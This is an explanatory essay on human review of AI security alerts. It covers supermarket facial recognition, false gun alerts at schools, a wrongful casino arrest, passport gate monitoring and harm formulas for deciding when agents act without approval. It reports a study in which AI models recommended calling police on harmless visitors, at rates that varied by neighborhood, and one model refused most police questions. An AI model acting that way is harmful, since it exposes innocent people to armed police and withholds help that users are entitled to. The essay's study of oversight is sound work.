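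The facial recognition software raised 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them (69%). About half of all alerts led staff to approach someone. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) reports that staff approached the wrong person in nine cases and asked two of those people to leave. The company's evaluator, the analytics firm Scarlatti, attributed all nine cases to failures in the human process, but the software also contributed, because each case began with a false alert that the human process should have stopped.

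How serious the nine errors seem depends on what they are compared with. There was one error per 25 million face scans, one per 194 alerts, or about one per 97 people whom staff approached, out of roughly 875. Consumer NZ, a consumer group, argued for counting errors per approach when the reported number was still five. That rate is the one that matters to a shopper whom staff approach.

The count of nine may also be too low. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical guest post by Sagen for a civil liberties group, quotes the official inquiry's estimate of up to 13 cases in which staff skipped the double check or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. The stores' notes on another 104 cases were incomplete. In 31 of these, staff had clearly approached someone but hadn't recorded whether the match was right. Sagen counts all 117 cases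 as potential failures. That is too harsh, because a missing note isn't a wrongful stop, but better notes might have added to the nine.

If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were wrong matches and only nine to 13 others got past the staff, the staff caught about 98% of the wrong matches, far more than the passport officers did. The staff had an easier task because they had one candidate to compare, they could check the video, and some of them had probably met the offender before.

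But the 98% is an upper limit. Staff confirmed over 300 matches without approaching anyone, so they had little chance of discovering an error in those. The counts also don't show how many of the 534 were real offenders whom staff failed to recognize.

The software's misses are even harder to count. Within a minute, the system deletes the image of anyone it doesn't match. This protects privacy, but it also removes the images an auditor would need to find out whether listed offenders had walked in unrecognized. A store would have to check its separate CCTV recordings instead.

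Scarlatti estimated that the system had reduced serious harm by 16%, or about 100 incidents, some of them prevented by deterrence alone. If that is right, many people would accept nine mistaken approaches in exchange. Sagen objects that the planned comparison with other stores failed when those stores stopped reporting regularly, and that the evaluation then relied on changes over time.

The privacy commissioner found that the trial complied with the law but was less sure about bias, because the software's developers hadn't trained it on New Zealand's population. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) therefore requires human checks to reduce the remaining risk to Māori and Pacific people. These checks may help less than they seem to, because many experiments have found that people are worse at matching faces of other ethnicities, so a reviewer can share the software's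 weakness. White and colleagues found the reverse in their passport test, where participants did slightly better on non-white faces, perhaps because the mostly white database contained fewer close lookalikes for those faces.

### When do a person and an AI beat the better of the two?

Suppose a share *e* of the software's answers are wrong, and a person rejects a share *c* of the wrong answers and a share *w* of the right ones. The two together make fewer errors than the software alone only if:

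*c* / *w* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The software in Hua and colleagues' experiment gave 12 right answers for every wrong one. To improve on the software's accuracy, a person therefore had to be more than 12 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Even if participants had caught every software error, their other mistakes mean they would have rejected about 23% of its right answers, making them only about four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

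Alert review is often much easier by this measure because so many alerts are wrong. The required ratio was about 2.3 in the New Zealand supermarkets, if the staff's confirmations were correct. It is about 0.01 when there are 1.9 true alerts for every 200 false ones, so almost any reviewer would reduce the total number of errors, even one who dismisses a worrying share of the real intruders. This is because the formula gives a missed intruder the same weight as an unnecessary dispatch. If missing an intruder is 100 times as bad, the required ratio is 100 times as high.

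The formula also shows why reviewers help less as detectors improve. If 95% of alerts were true, a reviewer would have to be 19 times as likely to reject a false alert as a true one to correct as many errors as they introduced. A reviewer who rejected 95% of false alerts and 5% of true ones would do no better than that.

The passport test also suggests that the false alerts left by a better detector are harder to judge. In an older experiment that White and colleagues cite, people compared a face with ten others taken from a much smaller collection and made errors 30% of the time. In the passport test, where software chose the candidates from more than a million faces, people made errors more than half the time. The older passport photos can explain only part of the increase, because people also struggled with lists that didn't include the applicant. A larger database lets the software find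 closer matches, including other people who look like the applicant.

A reviewer can still help if people and the software make mistakes on different cases. Mueller and colleagues asked another 111 people to rate how similar the faces in each pair looked. For pairs that showed the same person, the correlation between their ratings and the software's scores was about 0.5. Some pairs are therefore difficult for both people and software, but each may be able to correct some of the other's mistakes. In practice, people don't reliably correct the software's mistakes. Mueller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Carragher and Hancock in which the software made its errors either on pairs that people found easy or on pairs they found hard. With the software's help, people did no better when its errors were on the easy pairs than when they were on the hard ones.

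Some people use the software much better than others. The participants who were best at matching faces on their own also achieved the largest share of their possible improvement when they used it. Participants' answers to a questionnaire about trust in AI were unrelated to how much they gained. Choosing reviewers for their skill at matching faces would therefore probably help more than encouraging them to trust or distrust the software.

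The most promising way to combine human and software judgments is to take the final decision away from the reviewer. Hua and colleagues cite research in which the person and the software judged each pair independently and a statistical formula combined their answers, which was more accurate than either alone. Asking people to answer first isn't enough. In Hua and colleagues' own study, people answered first but also made the final decision, and they still did worse than the software. Independent judgments would be hard to get for alerts, because a reviewer who opens one already knows that the software has found a match.

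## Why are people wrongly stopped after a human has reviewed the alert?

Armed police can still respond to a false alert after a reviewer correctly cancels it if not everyone who might act on the alert knows about the cancellation. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers canceled a false gun alert within two minutes, but police still came and handcuffed a student. In two other cases, from Florida and Nevada, the people who checked the alert misjudged it.

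### Kenwood High School, October 20, 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside the school with friends for a ride home after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, the gun-detection software that the county's schools use, flagged the bag as a possible gun.

The first people to check the image worked for Omnilert. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the county sets aside $560,000 a year for a monitoring service in which the company's staff review alerts before passing them on. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that this stage removes 96% of the objects the software flags. Out of 10,000 flagged objects, the schools would therefore receive about 400. Fewer than 1% of those need the police, so the schools would report fewer than four. Omnilert's staff forwarded the image of Allen instead of dismissing the alert, but their job may be to pass on anything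 doubtful.

The alert reached the school system at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 three people had reviewed and canceled it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools. They were the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a "Maryland Safe Schools Facilitator" who worked with the county police, so one of the police's own colleagues knew by then that there was no gun.

Under the district's procedure, the response should have ended there, because the safety office contacts the police only if it validates an alert. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness".

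Kenwood's principal got the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. At 7:17, 11 minutes after the reviewers had canceled the alert, the principal reported it to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

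In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him. The principal told the inspector general's investigators about watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds. The principal noticed the cancellation only after that.

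Several details of the case come only from a lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026, and no court has ruled on them. According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the students allege that at least six police cars and eight officers came, and that the officers handcuffed and searched all four of them. They allege that one officer explained, "It's the Omnilert", and that another thanked them for not running away. They also allege that the principal sent the school resource officer a screenshot of the original footage.

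The students' lawyers say the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). Few of Omnilert's alerts have needed the police. If the other alerts have similar scores, the number can't be the chance of a real gun, and a principal who sees "90%" on a phone has no way of knowing that.

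### Fifteen people and one cancellation

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Banner's account of the inspector general's report. If the three reviewers were among them, the other 12 received a picture of a possible gunman but had no role in reviewing it.

Each extra recipient is another person who might call the police by mistake. Suppose 12 people receive every alert, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of overlooking the cancellation of a false one and calling the police. Over 2,000 false alerts, they would make 2.4 unnecessary calls on average, even if the reviewers never made a mistake. The one in 10,000 rate is invented, but a busy principal reading text messages in the evening would find it hard to be that reliable.

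The way the messages appeared made this mistake more likely. The inspector general found that someone viewing the image on a phone could miss the cancellation text if they zoomed in on the student's hand. A conscientious person would zoom in, so the principal may have missed the cancellation by trying to be careful. The original image, which still showed what looked like a gun, also remained in place after the reviewers' decision.

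It isn't clear how hard the image was to judge. The Banner reported that an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting and other problems with the picture but declined to release it, citing the company's privacy policy. Allen said police had shown him the image and that it "looked like a bag of chips". The inspector general found that the software had reacted mainly to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Three people canceled the alert within two minutes, but the principal, who had longer and could zoom in, still thought it was worth reporting.

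The report also became more alarming as people passed it on. Omnilert had flagged a possible gun for review, and the reviewers had decided there wasn't one. But the patrol officers heard about a suspicious person with a weapon. That description left out the cancellation, so an officer driving to the school had little reason to suspect that anyone had already ruled out a gun.

One member of the police department had helped cancel the alert and ten had received it, but the department's patrol officers apparently lacked this information. If the school resource officer was one of the ten, the cancellation may have reached that officer's phone too. The inspector general also warned that the school system loses control of the alert notifications once the police are involved, which could create dangerous situations.

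People should still be able to call the police about a canceled alert, because reviewers sometimes dismiss real incidents, and a principal who can see a gun through the office window must be free to call. But the caller should have to mention the cancellation. Saying "The safety office saw no gun in this picture, but I'm still worried" would probably have led to a different response, or at least to a call to the safety office first.

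The principal's call also came too late to be a good backup. If the gun had been real and the reviewers had validated the alert, they could have notified the police at 7:06, which was 11 minutes before the principal reported it.

### What the inspector general recommended

The school district said it had trained principals and assistant principals in person before switching Omnilert on. Investigators couldn't verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. They found the district had held only a few meetings about the alert system and had given no individual training. Without the logs, it is impossible to tell whether the principal had forgotten the procedure or never learned it.

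The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that school executives and police train on the procedures twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025. It had already told principals to take concerns to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools.

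Sending alerts to fewer people seems the most useful of these measures, because someone who never gets an alert can't misread it. Principals need to know quickly about a real gun, but the system could alert them only after the reviewers have validated the alert, which at Kenwood would have meant a delay of about two minutes. Training is weaker protection, because people have to remember a rule when they think a student may be armed. None of the reported measures clearly requires the school resource officer or the precinct to check an alert's status before sending patrol cars.

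The inspector general also considered complaints of racial bias and found no bias in the software, because it looks at moving objects and doesn't take race into account. But software can ignore race and still make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. The finding also doesn't cover the principal's decision to report the alert. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have reported it if Allen and his teammates had been white.

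### A clarinet in Florida

On December 9, 2025, ZeroEyes's gun-detection software flagged a student carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The company's reviewers confirmed the alert as a threat and notified the police, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), and the school went into lockdown.

The boy had come to school in camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day. He was holding the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to a police report obtained by WKMG News 6 (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025). The ZeroEyes reviewer saw the picture at the company's headquarters and presumably did not know about the dress-up day.

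The alert described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon pointed down a hallway. An officer searched classrooms but didn't find him or hear any commotion, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Zalaznick, in *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*. Dispatchers then told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument.

Accounts differ on how people discovered that the object was a clarinet. The Washington Post says someone looked more closely at the image sent to the police, while WKMG News 6 says it was discovered by further reviewing the school's cameras. If the original image was enough, the ZeroEyes reviewer could have spotted the clarinet with a longer look. If it took other footage, the reviewer needed access to more cameras, and looking harder at the same image might not have helped.

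The dispatchers in Florida were already in contact with the officers, so they could pass on the correction during the search, although the school was in lockdown by then. At Kenwood, the reviewers had correctly assessed the alert before any patrol car set off, but their assessment didn't reach the officers in time.

The superintendent said the safety system had worked as intended. Kylee Ciullo, a parent, agreed that ZeroEyes had done its job but complained that the school had told families about the instrument and not about the military costume. The costume makes the reviewer's mistake much more understandable. When a reviewer has a few seconds to decide about someone in a tactical vest who seems to be aiming a rifle down a school corridor, confirming the alert may well be the right decision, even if the alert turns out to be false.

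A quick call to the school office might have revealed that it was a dress-up day. But the call could also have gone unanswered while a gunman walked through the building, so I wouldn't expect a reviewer to wait for an answer.

### A face match in Reno

On September 17, 2023, face recognition software at the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger, a UPS truck driver, to a man the casino had barred months earlier for sleeping on the premises. Security staff stopped Killinger, and a police officer, Richard Jager, arrested him. He spent 12 hours under arrest, according to Futurism.

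Killinger's lawyer, Keyser-Cooper (2026), wrote in *Complaint* that the casino told the police its software had "positively identified" him as the barred man. Jager says on body-camera footage, quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, that the software reported a 100% match. CDLLife's *Trucker wrongly detained through casino's AI identification software now suing officer* gives the figure as 99.9%. A face recognition score normally measures only how alike two images are, even though either number sounds like near certainty about who he was.

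There was evidence against the match. Killinger said he wasn't the man, and CDLLife reports considerable differences in height and weight. An adult's height hardly changes in a few months, though weight can. Jager even said Killinger might have a "doppelgänger", but added that the two men were "strikingly similar".

Jager compared the faces himself and agreed that they matched, so although this looks like automation bias, he did more than accept the software's answer. But the software had already picked Killinger because he resembled the barred man, so seeing the same resemblance added little new evidence. Height is more useful because the software hadn't used it.

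Some invented numbers show how much more useful a large height difference can be than an officer's agreement that the faces match. Suppose half of the face matches of a given strength are wrong, and an officer who compares the faces agrees with 95% of the correct matches and 80% of the wrong ones. The officer's agreement raises the chance that a match is correct only from 50% to 54%. Now suppose the person's height differs greatly from the recorded height in one in 100 correct matches, because of a bad record, and in a third of the wrong ones. Finding such a difference cuts the chance from 50% to about 3%.

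Jager also had much less need to hurry than he would have had in a school with a suspected gunman. If he had let the right man go by mistake, the casino might have had to deal with someone sleeping there again. He had time to check Killinger's identity by some means other than his face.

Killinger settled with the casino but continued his case against Jager, and a federal judge allowed him to add the city as a defendant. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, a lawsuit alleges that poorly trained Reno officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches. That number is surprisingly large and remains an allegation.

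The mistake also nearly left no internal record. According to local coverage collected by the AI Incident Database, a Reno detective concluded that Jager had wrongly jailed Killinger, and testified to being ordered not to write a report about it. Without a report, other officers would have had little chance to learn from the case.

### Did the systems work as designed?

Omnilert and the Baltimore County school district both said the technology had worked as intended at Kenwood. That is a reasonable defense of the software, because the company and the district provide human reviewers to deal with its false alerts.

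Making the detector less sensitive would increase the risk of missing a real gun. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, in which an injured student alleges that the software failed to detect the gunman's weapon before he fired. No court has established that either, but schools are willing to put up with false alerts to avoid this kind of miss.

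The defense is less convincing for the system as a whole. If human review is part of the safeguard, so is the handling of the reviewers' decision, which failed at Kenwood. The district effectively conceded this when it promised retraining and reminders about the procedure.

The principal had a good reason to tell a police officer. They had seen what looked like a gun, had tried to reach the safety office and didn't know the alert had been cancelled. Failing to report a real gun would have been far worse than reporting a bag of chips by mistake.

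County police said their officers responded in proportion to the information they had, according to Particle.news' *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance*. Officers who hear that someone at a school has a weapon have to assume it may be true, and waiting for certainty could get people killed. That justifies going quickly and being ready for a gunman, but whether they needed to point guns at a teenager or handcuff him depends on what they could see when they arrived. It also doesn't excuse the department for failing to tell them the alert had been cancelled.

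### Where a different step would have helped

| Case | Who was right? | Who had authority? | What information was lost? | What would have stopped the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood High School | The three reviewers who canceled the alert | The reviewers could cancel the alert, but the principal and the school resource officer could still set off a police response | The cancellation | The school resource officer or the precinct checks the alert's status before sending patrol cars |
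| Lawton Chiles Middle School | Whoever took the closer look that identified the instrument | ZeroEyes's reviewers could confirm the alert and notify the police | The dress-up day, which the remote reviewers probably didn't know about | A second look at the image or at other cameras before the lockdown, at the cost of some delay if the gun is real |
| Peppermill Casino | Killinger, who said he was the wrong man | Jager, who decided to make the arrest | Little was lost, but Jager gave the face match more weight than the evidence against it | A rule against arresting anyone on a face match alone, with a check of height and identity first |

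## When should a system act before a person approves?

Waiting for approval takes time, and some incidents end quickly. *Balancing Automation and Control* (Boucher, 2025), a guide from the surveillance company LVT, argues that many threats get past security in the time between a guard noticing something and acting on it. An agent can flash lights or play a warning immediately.

The argument for acting before approval holds only when the incident develops faster than the review and the automatic action would change the outcome. If a thief has already driven off, sounding a siren at the empty loading bay achieves nothing. Review takes from the few seconds ZeroEyes advertises to the two minutes it took at Kenwood High School, and longer when alerts queue.

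### A shooting, a break-in and an open door

A delay could do the most harm during a shooting. Blair and Schweit (2014), in *A Study of Active Shooter Incidents in the United States*, examined 160 attacks from 2000 to 2013 for the FBI. Of the 63 whose length they could establish, 44 ended within five minutes, including 23 within two. If a reviewer starts at the first shot and takes two minutes, more than a third of those 63 attacks will be over before anyone calls the police. A five-second review would take little of that time, and the reviewer would have longer if a camera detected the gun before the first shot.

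An earlier call to the police often wouldn't stop the shooter, though. At least 107 of the 160 attacks ended before officers arrived and could confront the attacker. Blair and Schweit cite a 2007 survey in which police reached reported violent crimes in under ten minutes only 53% of the time. If officers need eight minutes and the attack lasts four, calling them two minutes sooner helps the wounded but doesn't shorten the attack. Two minutes could matter a great deal where police are very close. According to Campus Safety Magazine, officers arrived in about three minutes at the five attacks with the most casualties, but the attackers had already shot many people. A two-minute review before the call would have delayed the officers' arrival to about five minutes.

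People inside the building can react sooner than the police. In 21 of the attacks, unarmed people restrained the shooter, and many others presumably hid or ran. Automating a warning to the occupants may therefore be more useful than automating the police call. However, a false warning can put a whole school into lockdown, as happened with the clarinet in Florida.

Break-ins usually leave more time, but not always enough. The Louvre thieves were in and out in less than seven minutes, according to Security Management, and the police were only 30 seconds behind them, so a one-minute approval step could have determined whether they were caught. The guards were delayed by having to find the right camera. Software could have put its feed on screen when the window alarm sounded, without first classifying anyone as a thief.

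If the burglar who forced the warehouse's back door needs ten minutes to load a van, there is plenty of time for a 45-second review. A burglar who grabs a laptop and leaves within 40 seconds would be gone before the review ended, but guards ten minutes away wouldn't catch that person anyway. Only an immediate response on site, such as a spoken warning, might stop that theft.

Someone can follow a badge holder through a door in the few seconds before it closes. Even a five-second review is too slow to stop them, and an automatic lock doesn't help because the door is already open. A second door gives a reviewer time to check, because anyone who slips through the first still has to get through the second. NSI's *Publication of BS EN 50518:2019* (2019), a bulletin from a British body that certifies security companies, describes the European standard for centers that monitor alarms. Centers that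 handle security alarms must have two entrance doors with a small lobby between them, and an interlock normally prevents both from being open at once. Few offices would accept that arrangement when staff are arriving in the morning. They can send a guard to find the intruder afterwards, and by then a minute's review rarely makes much difference.

### Ranking actions by harm and reversibility

*AI agents in physical security* suggests letting software open a repair ticket for outdated firmware on its own but requiring stronger review before it disables a camera or cuts off a door controller. An agent's possible responses to an intruder can be ranked in the same way, by how much harm each would do if the alert were false and whether anyone could undo it in time.

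| Action | Harm if the alert is false | Can anyone undo it? | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save footage | A small loss of privacy | Yes, by deleting it | Act at once |
| Switch a camera view | The guard may lose sight of something else | Yes, in a second | Act at once, on a spare screen |
| Play a spoken warning | It startles or insults someone with a right to be there | No, though someone can apologize | Act at once on a closed site, but review first in public places |
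| Refuse entry | A delay, or a person stranded outside | Yes, if someone is there to open the door | Act at once if staff can help |
| Lock an area | People may be unable to reach safety | The lock yes, the panic no | Block entry only, with immediate review |
| Call guards | A wasted walk, or an unpleasant confrontation | Until they arrive | Act at once if they are unarmed and nearby |
| Call armed police | Officers may point guns at an innocent person, or shoot | Until they arrive, if they hear of the cancellation | Wait for approval |

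Saving footage is unusual because waiting for approval is harder to undo than acting. Security Management describes people who fake a fall in a shop and wait to file a claim until the company has deleted the video. An agent could save footage of every apparent fall as it happens, and staff could delete the irrelevant clips later. The harm to privacy would grow if staff never deleted them.

Boucher promotes automatic spoken warnings but describes cases where even this seemingly low-risk action could go badly. An elderly person may have wandered onto a construction site, or someone near the property may be having a mental health crisis. A sudden voice from a loudspeaker might frighten either of them without resolving the situation.

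A single agent can also take several of these actions in a row. Verkada's system can go from a spoken warning to a police call within minutes, and a customer who is comfortable automating the warning may not have a good reason to automate the call. It makes sense to require a person's approval between the two.

The alarm industry already accepts some delay before calling the police. According to the British standards body BSI, no alarm system has a direct connection to the police. The European standard defines an "alarm handling delay", in which a monitoring center holds an alarm and reviews its status to avoid unnecessary calls. The customer has to authorize canceling alarms this way. Kiwa's *Interpretation document MARC & ATSP*, a certifier's reading of the same standard, allows either human or non-human intervention once the center has verified an alarm, so the delay doesn't guarantee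 that a person decides what happens next.

### Why people must be able to get out

An agent that locks a door can trap people inside as well as keep others out. A fire can start during a lockdown, the attacker may already be inside, or the agent may have ordered the lockdown by mistake. Fire-safety rules therefore allow software to control who enters, but require that people inside be able to leave regardless of what the software does.

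The exit has to open even when other systems have failed. In a fire, the power or network may go down and smoke may block the cameras' view. Someone in the corridor has no time to find a badge or wait for a guard to approve a request. A handle or bar that physically releases the lock works without power, a network, cameras, a badge or a guard's approval.

Even heavily protected alarm-monitoring centers have to follow this principle. NSI's bulletin lists solid masonry walls at least 200 mm thick and bullet-resistant doors for centers that handle security alarms, but their emergency exits must open outwards and have a release that people can operate from inside. The electric locks on the entrance lobby need a mechanical override. The standard also recommends an emergency way in for when nobody inside can open the door, which would matter just as much to police outside a school in lockdown.

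The rules for schools, offices and shops vary by country, and some allow a short delay at certain exits. A buyer can still ask whether everyone could leave if the agent locked the building by mistake and then crashed. The principle also rules out locking the front door to hold a suspected shoplifter.

A lockdown that blocks only entry can still hurt people. A student in the corridor when the classroom doors lock may be stuck there with the attacker. That's a reason to have a person check the cameras immediately, even if the doors lock first.

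### Officers watching automated border gates

Britain's automated passport gates have kept a human on the loop for years. The country introduced them in 2008 and had 293 at 21 ports of entry by 2023. A gate compares a live photo of the traveler with the photo in the passport's chip, and it refers the traveler to an officer if the faces don't match or government records show a problem. Otherwise it opens. A monitoring officer supervises several gates on a screen and can intervene, while a roving officer watches the queue for children at risk and anyone else who needs a closer look. A referrals officer deals with the people the gates don't accept.

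The gates can admit people without an officer, but only an officer can make the final decision to refuse entry. A traveler who is wrongly referred to an officer loses some time in another queue, and the officer can correct the mistake. A wrong admission is much harder to undo because the traveler is already in the country. That is a reason to have officers approve admissions, but the design makes sense because nearly all travelers are entitled to enter and stopping every one of them would cause enormous delays. The border therefore relies on the gates making very few wrong admissions and on officers noticing any that occur.

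*A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) found that officers monitoring the gates often worked longer without a break than the guidance recommends. Neal was the independent chief inspector of borders, and the inspection team visited Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted in May 2023. The guidance recommends that monitoring officers work for no more than 30 minutes without a break, and never more than an hour. Officers at all three airports said they regularly exceeded the hour. Inspectors saw monitoring officers at Stansted work for an hour and 45 minutes, and an officer at Luton reported working for almost two hours. The Home Office had accepted the one-hour limit after an earlier inspection and closed the matter after reissuing the instructions.

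The officers had other distractions. The Stansted gates broke down four times in two hours, and monitoring officers had to log the faults and try to restart the system. Stansted had up to 30 gates open with one roving officer, although the guidance recommends at least two for more than ten gates. Many officers had no radios, so they shouted or waved to each other. When a traveler at Heathrow triggered an alert on Home Office systems, a manager took eight minutes to reach the desk and then asked whether somebody had called.

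Out-of-date records added to the officers' work. Some travelers had been refused permission to live in Britain and later received it, but the refusal was still on file, so the gates kept referring them to officers. At busy times Stansted needed six referrals officers.

Inspectors also saw a monitoring officer step in when a gate's exit doors stuck open, which could have let someone through without any checks. The officer noticed at once, left the desk against the usual guidance, stopped the traveler and confirmed with a colleague that the gate had cleared them. A stuck door is easier to notice than a wrongly accepted impostor, because the gate opens and closes as usual for the impostor.

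Neal concluded that the protection of the border was "neither effective nor efficient". The inspection was a snapshot of how officers worked at three airports, so it can't show how many people were wrongly let through. Managers couldn't say much about errors either, because they received weekly totals of travelers and referrals without the detailed reasons that an older system had provided. The Home Office's *Response to the re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2024) fully accepted five of the six new recommendations and partly accepted the other, but the earlier acceptance of the one-hour limit had changed little.

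### Can an agent judge when to call the police?

An agent that acts without a person's approval needs good enough judgment. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tested this in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, using 928 videos that Ring home camera owners had shared on a neighborhood app in 2019. Each video showed one person near a home in the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area. Paid annotators classified what the person was doing, and 39% of the videos showed a theft or break-in, including attempts.

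The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each video. They asked in separate prompts whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police, and repeated each prompt three times.

The models recommended calling the police far more often than they reported a crime. Gemini never reported a crime but recommended calling the police in 46% of its responses. Claude reported a crime in 12% of its responses and recommended calling the police in 44%. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about four times out of five, and recommended calling them in 20% of the answers it gave. In one video, a visitor stood by a door looking at some papers. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening, but when asked about the police, it suggested calling them because of possible mail theft.

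Those two answers can be consistent, since people also call the police about suspicions. The results for harmless videos are harder to defend. When the annotators saw no crime, GPT-4 recommended the police in 12% of its answers, Gemini in 39% and Claude in 43%. People tend to share alarming clips on such an app, so crimes were much more common in the sample than at an ordinary front door. If one visit in 1,000 were a crime, a model that recommended the police for harmless visits as often as Gemini did would suggest about 385 needless calls for each crime.

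The models also disagreed with each other. Claude gave a different kind of answer from Gemini on 65% of the videos and from GPT-4 on 77%. But each model gave different responses to the same video at most 10% of the time, so asking the same model again would have exposed few of its mistakes.

The models were not told where the videos came from, but their answers varied with the neighborhood. After accounting for the activity, the time of day and other factors, Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighborhoods with a higher share of white residents. Without these adjustments, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in mostly white neighborhoods (65%) than elsewhere (52%) when the video showed a crime. None of the models made significantly more needless recommendations in one kind of neighborhood than in the other.

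The person's skin tone didn't make any model more likely to recommend the police. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because developers have worked specifically on skin-tone bias. A company that tested only for skin-tone bias would have missed the differences between neighborhoods.

All three models are long out of date, so the study is more useful for deciding what to test than for judging how current agents behave. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested four newer but fairly small open vision-language models on footage labeled as either fighting or normal. Accuracy ranged from 82% to 86%, and false-positive rates from 8.5% to 24.5%. Giving the models examples helped some of them on a broader set of crimes but tended to increase false positives. Blurring faces for privacy lowered accuracy in all four models and raised one model's false-positive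 rate by 10.5 percentage points. The researchers judged the models promising for simple tasks such as detecting fights, but not yet reliable enough for complex autonomous surveillance.

Whether a system should act before a person approves also depends on the wording of its prompt. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to output 1 if a video shows "any deviant, abnormal or criminal behavior" and 0 otherwise. A man walking backwards across a parking lot is behaving abnormally but doesn't need a police response, and an agent that acts on the 1 alone can't distinguish him from a car thief.

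The best models of late 2026 are much better at interpreting images but still make odd mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

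These scores don't translate directly into error rates for a security camera. Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it is harder than a set of questions about average pictures. Surveillance footage has its own problems, such as darkness and rain. But an agent watching a loading bay has to interpret similar scenes every night, so its performance on repeated tries matters more than a single good answer.

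### How one misreading becomes several

An agent that takes several steps can turn one small mistake into a serious response, as with the cleaner whose failed badge eventually led to a police call. Security Management calls this compounding error and considers it perhaps the biggest risk specific to agents.

Errors compound when an agent's later steps rely on its earlier conclusions without rechecking the evidence. Benschop and colleagues' method has this weakness. One model describes the video in words, and a second program, which never receives the video, picks the label that best fits the description. If the model describes an umbrella as a rifle, the second program can't correct the mistake.

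Suppose an agent's first step misreads 3% of harmless scenes as threats, and three more steps follow before the agent calls the police. If each later step examined the scene afresh and caught half of the remaining mistakes, the agent would call the police for about 0.4% of harmless scenes. If each later step only read the first step's description and caught 5% of the remaining mistakes, the agent would call for about 2.6%, nearly seven times as many. The number of steps would be the same in both cases, and the logs might look equally thorough.

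A person who approves the agent's final summary may repeat the same mistake. They might call the police after reading "Armed man ignored two warnings" when the original clip shows someone with an umbrella and headphones. Brian Allen, an attorney who advises companies on technology governance, told Security Management that having "a human in the loop" isn't enough by itself. Companies also have to decide where the person comes in, why that point is appropriate and what should make the person step in. For an agent like this one, the best point is probably just before the first irreversible action, with the original video on the screen. People can also mislead agents through what the agents read or see.

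### Comparing the total harm

Human reviewers make mistakes too, as the passport officers and the ZeroEyes reviewers did. But a mistake by a reviewer or an agent doesn't by itself settle whether the agent should wait for approval. For each action, a site has to compare the total harm, including harm from delay, when the agent acts alone and when a person must approve first.

Let *p* be the share of alerts that are true, *F* the harm from acting on a false alert, and *B* the harm that a prompt action prevents in a real incident. A reviewer cancels a share *c* of the false alerts and wrongly dismisses a share *m* of the true ones. For the true alerts that the reviewer approves, the delay wastes a share *s* of the benefit. The average harm per alert is then:

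acting at once = (1 − *p*)*F*

waiting for approval = (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*F* + *pB*(*m* + (1 − *m*)*s*)

The values in this example are invented. Suppose a site gets 1,000 alerts, of which ten are real. An attentive reviewer dismisses 95% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 5% of the real ones. A needless spoken warning does 1 unit of harm. In a real incident, an immediate warning prevents 500 units of harm, while one that waits for review prevents 250. A needless visit from armed police does 1,000 units of harm. In a real incident, sending police immediately prevents 10,000 units of harm, while waiting for review reduces that to 9,000.

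| Action and arrangement | Harm from false alerts | Harm from delay and wrong dismissals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken warning at once | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Spoken warning after approval | 50 | 2,625 | 2,675 |
| Armed police at once | 990,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Armed police after approval | 49,500 | 14,500 | 64,000 |
| Armed police after approval by a tired reviewer | 49,500 | 46,000 | 95,500 |

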